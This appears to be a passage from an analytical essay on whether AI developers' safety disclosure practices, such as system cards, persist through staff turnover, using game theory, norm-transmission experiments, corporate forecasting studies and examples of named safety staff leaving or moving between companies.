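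### What a departing manager has to lose

The earlier calculations about retaliation treated each firm as a single player that lasts as long as the firm. But a manager decides what to publish, and she may count only the consequences that arrive while she is still there. Suppose the firm's discount factor is 0.9 and she has a 20% chance of leaving before each new release. Her own discount factor is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If rivals take four releases to respond to a lapse, reporting a failed test is the better choice only with a discount factor of about 0.76 or more, so she would hide the failure even though the firm would do better to report it. If rivals responded at once, 0.72 would be more than enough for her to report it. Turnover therefore mainly threatens the parts of a practice that outsiders can't easily check, where rivals are likely to respond slowly.

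If releases come two months apart, a 20% chance of leaving between them is very high, since it implies a 74% chance of leaving within a year. Someone who typically stays for three years has about a 6% chance of leaving between releases, which gives her a discount factor of about 0.85. Ordinary turnover wouldn't end reporting in this example.

A departure is more dangerous to the convention when the manager knows about it in advance. If she will be gone before rivals can respond, she can hide bad results at each of her last four releases and leave her successor to deal with the consequences.

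She may also care what happens to the company after she leaves, perhaps because she owns shares in it. Even with the 20% chance of leaving, reporting becomes the better choice if she values payoffs after her departure at about 7% or more of their full value. Owning shares could easily lead her to value them that much, but only if concealment eventually lowers the share price.

### How overlapping careers can sustain cooperation

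Overlapping terms can also give people a reason to cooperate when none of them will stay for long. Suppose three people check a company's safety evaluations. Each stays for three years, and every year one leaves and one joins. Whoever checks thoroughly gives up 3 units of value, and each of the three people, including her, gains 2. She would therefore rather leave the checking to the others.

Now suppose the custom is that the two newer members check while the member in her final year does not, and that if a newer member ever shirks, everyone stops checking for good. A member who follows the custom gets 1 in each of her first two years and 4 in her last, for a total of 6. If she shirks in her first year, she gets 2 that year and nothing afterwards, so she does the checking.

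If all three joined and left together, the custom would collapse. Nobody would check in the last year, because no reward could follow. Nobody would then have a reason to check in the second year, or in the first, so all three would end up with nothing.

Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, developed a general theory in which people with limited careers cooperate more when their organisation has no fixed end, and in which it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved a version of the folk theorem for such organisations. Their members can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome if careers are long enough and overlap for long enough. Like the original theorem, his version does not determine which outcome they will reach.

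### What successors need to know

In the example, everyone knows whether anybody has ever shirked. Suppose instead that newcomers know nothing about the years before they joined. If a second-year member shirks, only the youngest member both sees it and is still there the next year to punish him. If she punishes him by not checking, the newest arrival sees only that she hasn't done her share and may later punish her for it. She would then get 2 in the year she punished him and 2 in her final year, compared with 1 and 4 if she kept checking, so she is better off not punishing him. The second-year member can work this out, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter him.

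Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, proved that cooperation can fail in some games if new entrants see only recent history. *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* analyses a case in which each generation supports the previous one in the hope that the next will do the same. When knowledge of the past is only slightly imperfect, this support can survive if people randomise their choices in the right way, but it disappears once small random differences in their preferences are added.

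Predecessors can tell their successors what happened. Lagunoff and Matsui (2004), in *Organizations and overlapping generations games*, modelled organisations in which each manager learns about the past only from the previous manager. When communicating takes effort, their folk theorem requires managers to care at least somewhat about their successors. They proved that cooperation is possible if the messages are public and either communicating takes little enough effort or managers care enough. Punishments sometimes come long after both the offender and the victim have left.

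System cards are public, and if companies keep publishing them for ten years, a new employee could read them all in a few weeks. But the cards only record what a company reported, not that somebody had to argue for including one failed test or that somebody left another one out. A private handover note could preserve both facts, but rivals wouldn't see it.

Laboratory evidence that people take advantage of overlap is weak. *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001) found that participants failed to exploit the game's structure. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) studied two-person organisations, some of which replaced one member at a time and some both at once. When membership overlapped, newcomers paid attention to the organisation's history, as the theory requires, but this didn't raise cooperation substantially. It seems safer to treat the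 theorems as proof that a practice can survive turnover than as a reason to expect that it will.

### Passing on an arbitrary practice

Psychologists have tested whether a practice outlives its founders when people have no reason to cheat. In 1961 Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell put groups of people in a dark room, where a stationary point of light appears to move, and had them say aloud how far they thought it moved. People without outside influence said about four inches. Some groups began with confederates who said 15 or 16 inches, and the experimenters then replaced the members one at a time. The first newcomers gave higher estimates than people without outside influence, but estimates fell back towards four inches over successive replacements.

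MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, suspected that the imposed estimate had been too extreme and too narrow. They ran groups of four that each began with three confederates. The confederates gave estimates of 9 to 15 inches in some groups and 15 to 21 inches in others. MacNeil and Sherif replaced one person after every 30 rounds and continued for eight generations with no confederates present.

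| Generation without confederates | Estimates still within 9–15 inches | Estimates still within 15–21 inches |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 91% | 63% |
| 2nd | 83% | 28% |
| 4th | 72% | 5% |
| 6th | 37% | 1% |
| 8th | 27% | 2% |

If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in the fourth generation had met a confederate. Yet almost three-quarters of the estimates in the moderate condition still followed the confederates' range, while hardly any did in the extreme condition. The difference is large, though each condition had only two groups.

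Karl Weick and David Gilfillan's 1971 experiment is closer to a convention, because its participants had to coordinate. Three people each chose a number from 0 to 10 without communicating, and the numbers had to add up to a target. At least 25 procedures for choosing the numbers would work. The experimenters taught each group either an easy procedure or a difficult one and then replaced its members one by one over 11 generations. According to MacNeil and Sherif, groups with a difficult procedure had changed to an easier one by the fourth generation, while groups with an easy procedure kept it to the end, even though others were just as easy.

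These experiments separate two senses of "arbitrary". The easy procedures were arbitrary in Lewis's sense, which requires that another regularity could have served equally well, and they survived. The difficult procedures and extreme estimates were arbitrary in that newcomers left to themselves would have chosen something else, which made them less likely to last. By analogy, publishing a card on release day could survive many changes of staff, because newcomers have little reason to prefer another day. Publishing a 30,000-word card is more vulnerable, because each new team will notice how much work it takes.

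Newcomers also keep a practice longer when they can't tell whether changing it would help. In *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*, Caldwell and Eve (2014) paid people to build tall towers from spaghetti and modelling clay. People built in chains, one after another, and each first saw photographs of two earlier towers. The first person in each chain saw a design the experimenters had chosen, while the last three saw only towers built by other participants. Half the chains believed that their towers would undergo a structural test before being measured. The test never took place, but people who expected it copied more closely. The last three builders in those chains kept an average of 1.9 or 2.5 of the original design's four features, depending on the design, compared with 1.4 or 1.1 in the other chains.

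Safety testing often involves this kind of uncertainty. A new employee can seldom tell whether a test prevented an accident or whether none would have happened anyway, so she has some reason to copy her predecessors. But copying also preserves useless tests. One of the two tower designs was known to be worse, yet people who expected the structural test copied it faithfully. The time and money a safety test takes are also much easier to see than its benefit, which gives a busy team a reason to try dropping it.

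### Telling the next person what to do

The experiments on lights and towers let newcomers observe other people's choices. *Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Inter-Generational Games* (Schotter and Sopher, 2000) compared observation with explicit advice. Two players each chose 1 or 2. If both chose 1, the first player got 150 and the second got 50. If both chose 2, the amounts were reversed. If they chose differently, neither got anything. Each pair played once and then handed over to another pair. Players also received half of what their successors earned, so they had a reason to give good advice.

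In the main version, players could see every earlier choice and read a private message from their predecessor. They coordinated in 47 of 81 generations. After the 52nd generation, the experimenters started two branches. In one, players saw the complete history but received no advice, and they coordinated less than a third of the time. In the other, players received advice but saw only the previous generation's history, and they coordinated about as often as in the main version. Each version produced only one chain of generations, so chance events early in a chain may have influenced everything that followed.

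Players often followed advice even when it seemed mistaken. The experimenters asked players what they expected their opponents to do, so they could tell when the advice conflicted with a player's own best choice. Players followed the advice in 32 of the 62 cases where it did. But advice didn't make conventions permanent. Both players chose 2 for nine generations in a row, and that outcome later almost disappeared for 42 generations.

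A developer's past system cards are like the history in this experiment because they are consistent with several rules about which models need a card. A departing colleague can advise new staff on which rule the company was following and how it expected rivals to react. If the whole evaluation team leaves at once, the company may not have that advice to go with the cards.

Soldiers on the Western Front passed on conventions in both ways. The political scientist Robert Axelrod describes this in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), drawing on Tony Ashworth's study of trench warfare. Opposing battalions often held the same positions for weeks, and in quiet sectors each side refrained from shooting to kill as long as the other did. They had no formal agreement, and their commanders opposed the practice. Battalions rotated out of the front line about every eight days, which could have ended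 each truce before it was established.

The departing soldiers told the new ones what to expect. One experienced soldier explained that the Germans would leave them alone if they left the Germans alone. French troops handing over a sector to the British explained that they fired two shots for every one that came over but never fired first. The new arrivals therefore learned to retaliate as well as to hold back. The enemy troops usually hadn't been replaced on the same day, so they still remembered the old pattern and could teach it by their own behaviour.

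Similarly, a new head of safety at one AI developer meets rivals who still expect that company to publish. But Axelrod's evidence comes from letters, diaries and memoirs, and the truces that made the best stories may have been unusually stable. Even though soldiers knew the convention, many truces eventually broke down when headquarters ordered raids, which soldiers couldn't fake because they had to produce prisoners or casualties.

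### When finance chiefs and chief executives leave

Companies' forecasts of their own earnings offer better statistical evidence about turnover and disclosure. American companies can choose whether to tell investors what they expect to earn in the coming quarter. To examine what happened when the executives in charge changed, Brochet, Faurel and McVay (2011), in *Manager-Specific Effects on Earnings Guidance*, identified 850 changes of chief executive and 1,143 of chief financial officer between 2001 and 2008.

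Among companies that had forecast frequently, 63% still published a forecast in the quarter after one of these changes. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of turnover, because even frequent forecasters skipped some quarters. Brochet and colleagues estimated that replacing the finance chief reduced the likelihood of a forecast in the next quarter by about 7%, or more than 13% if the new one had no forecasting experience. New finance chiefs apparently needed time to learn the business, but the study found no evidence that these interruptions lasted more than two quarters.

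Interruptions to forecasts lasted much longer after a change of chief executive, for at least two years. But the new chief executive may not have caused them. Some followed poor performance and others coincided with a new chairman of the board, so the company may have wanted a different policy and chosen a leader to carry it out. When another employer had hired the departing executive away, which is less likely to reflect a decision by the company, the association with interrupted forecasts disappeared for chief executives but remained for finance chiefs.

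Turnover could also lead companies to start disclosing. There was some evidence that companies that had not been issuing forecasts became more likely to do so after hiring a chief executive from outside, and new chief executives with forecasting experience tended to bring a lasting increase in forecasting.

If AI developers are similar, losing the person who runs the evaluations should delay a card or make it vaguer, while a new chief executive might change the policy permanently. The effect of a new chief executive is largely untested, because Sam Altman and Dario Amodei ran OpenAI and Anthropic when the early cards appeared in 2023 and were still running them in late 2026. The record so far mostly shows how disclosure survives turnover among their employees.

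### People who left and people who moved

Staff turnover at AI developers has been considerable. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left and wrote in a public letter that it was hard to let values govern what people did.

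*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) cites public departures at several developers as evidence that safety concerns may not influence decisions made under competitive pressure. These departures are a partial sample, because people who leave on good terms have less reason to explain themselves in public. But they suggest that people with safety concerns may be more likely to leave. Suppose half of a ten-person team would object if the company dropped an important test. If 30% of the objectors and 15% of the others leave each year, and half of their replacements are objectors, the number of objectors will eventually fall from five to about three, even if the company never tries to hire more compliant people.

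When staff leave, a company can also lose the reasoning behind a practice. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, who helped write OpenAI's 2019 analysis of why developers need to cooperate on safety, have both left the company. Askell went to Anthropic, and Brundage later founded a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers. OpenAI continued to publish system cards for its major models, but this doesn't show that the original reasoning survived among its staff, because the pledges and later the law also gave it reasons to publish.

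Several of Anthropic's founders, including Amodei, had worked at OpenAI when it held back the full version of GPT-2, so they started their company with experience of releasing a model cautiously while rivals did not. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and then to Thinking Machines in February 2025. Two of Thinking Machines' co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, left for OpenAI in January 2026, but the company still published model cards that July.

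People in the jobs most closely connected with safety have also moved between developers. Andrea Vallone, who led research at OpenAI on how its models should respond to users in distress, left for Anthropic around the end of 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, the person responsible for its framework on dangerous abilities. California makes such moves easier, because its courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

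The movement of staff between developers offers another explanation for the similarities in their practices. A recruit can reproduce a test because it is how she learned to do the job, without her new employer deciding to imitate anyone. She can also offer a well-informed expectation of what her former colleagues will do next, which system cards lack. Confidentiality limits what she can say, but she can say that they would be shocked by a missing card without revealing a secret. If movement of staff matters, a developer's tests should become more like a rival's after it hires the rival's evaluators, and the resemblance should be strongest in details that no law or pledge requires.

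Turnover may not have harmed xAI's disclosure. About half of its twelve founders had left by February 2026, and it published its first extensive model card later that year. This resembles the companies that began issuing forecasts after a change in leadership. But California's disclosure law had taken effect in January and SpaceX had taken over xAI in February, so the departures may be unrelated to the model card.

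### Gradual drift

A practice can also weaken while everyone believes they are following it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986. Engineers had repeatedly found erosion in the rubber seals of the shuttle's booster rockets. The damage seemed more acceptable after each safe flight, without anyone having to decide to ignore safety. Eventually, people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was dangerous.

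Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are prone to the same process. They identify four causes: pressure to release products, false reassurance from earlier successes, barriers that keep information from the people who need it, and overseers who lose their independence. In their view, a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster, because the procedures come to allow more risk.

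Staff turnover could speed up the decay of a standard. A recruit may take the current standard as normal, while someone who has watched it fall for five years knows how far it has fallen. Jacobs and Campbell explained the decay in their experiment similarly, since each newcomer gave estimates a little closer to the natural figure than those of the people they learned from. If every new head of testing keeps 90% of the predecessor's tests, 59% remain after five changes and 35% after ten. A rival that compares each card only with the previous one would never see a drop large enough to provoke retaliation.

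But newcomers can notice risks that their colleagues have stopped seeing, and some bring stricter habits they learned elsewhere. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that these cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves would be much harder to find. The many weakened commitments in developers' safety frameworks are consistent with drift, but also with a deliberate decision to promise less.

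### Habits and procedures

Whether a practice survives a departure depends partly on whether the company has institutionalised it. The sociologist Zucker (1987) identified two features of an institutionalised practice: people treat it as a rule, and it forms part of formal structures that don't depend on particular people. A release checklist that blocks a launch until the system card is ready has both features, while a senior researcher's insistence on always including the worst result has neither, unless her colleagues come to treat it as a rule.

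Developers' frameworks, evaluation contracts and legal duties already put many procedures in writing, and these remain in place when staff leave. But a written procedure can require a card to cover biological weapons without specifying how hard to look or which ambiguous results deserve a warning. Those judgments depend more on habit, and are also the hardest parts of a practice for rivals to check.

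Making a practice routine can also stop it from being a convention. Suppose a company publishes a model card because a checklist requires one, and nobody remembers that the company started because its rivals published theirs. If the rivals stopped, the company would probably continue, at least until someone questioned the expense. The practice would have survived turnover, but it would no longer depend on the company expecting its rivals to do the same. The company would also no longer deter its rivals from stopping, since they would have no reason to fear that it would stop in response.

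A company could preserve the connection by writing down its reasons as well as its rules. OpenAI's framework partly does this for safeguards in its clause about careless rivals. A successor who had never met the people who wrote it could still follow that conditional strategy. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies record safety objections formally and answer them in writing. They propose this to give dissenters more influence, but the records would also let future employees read the argument for a test after the person who made it had left.

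Outside evaluators can also keep some of this memory. METR's staff may still remember what Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed, even after the employees who prepared the disclosures have left. That requires long relationships, just as Kandori's theorem requires long overlaps. Apollo Research's four-month pilot at OpenAI is probably too short for Apollo's team to see much staff turnover there.
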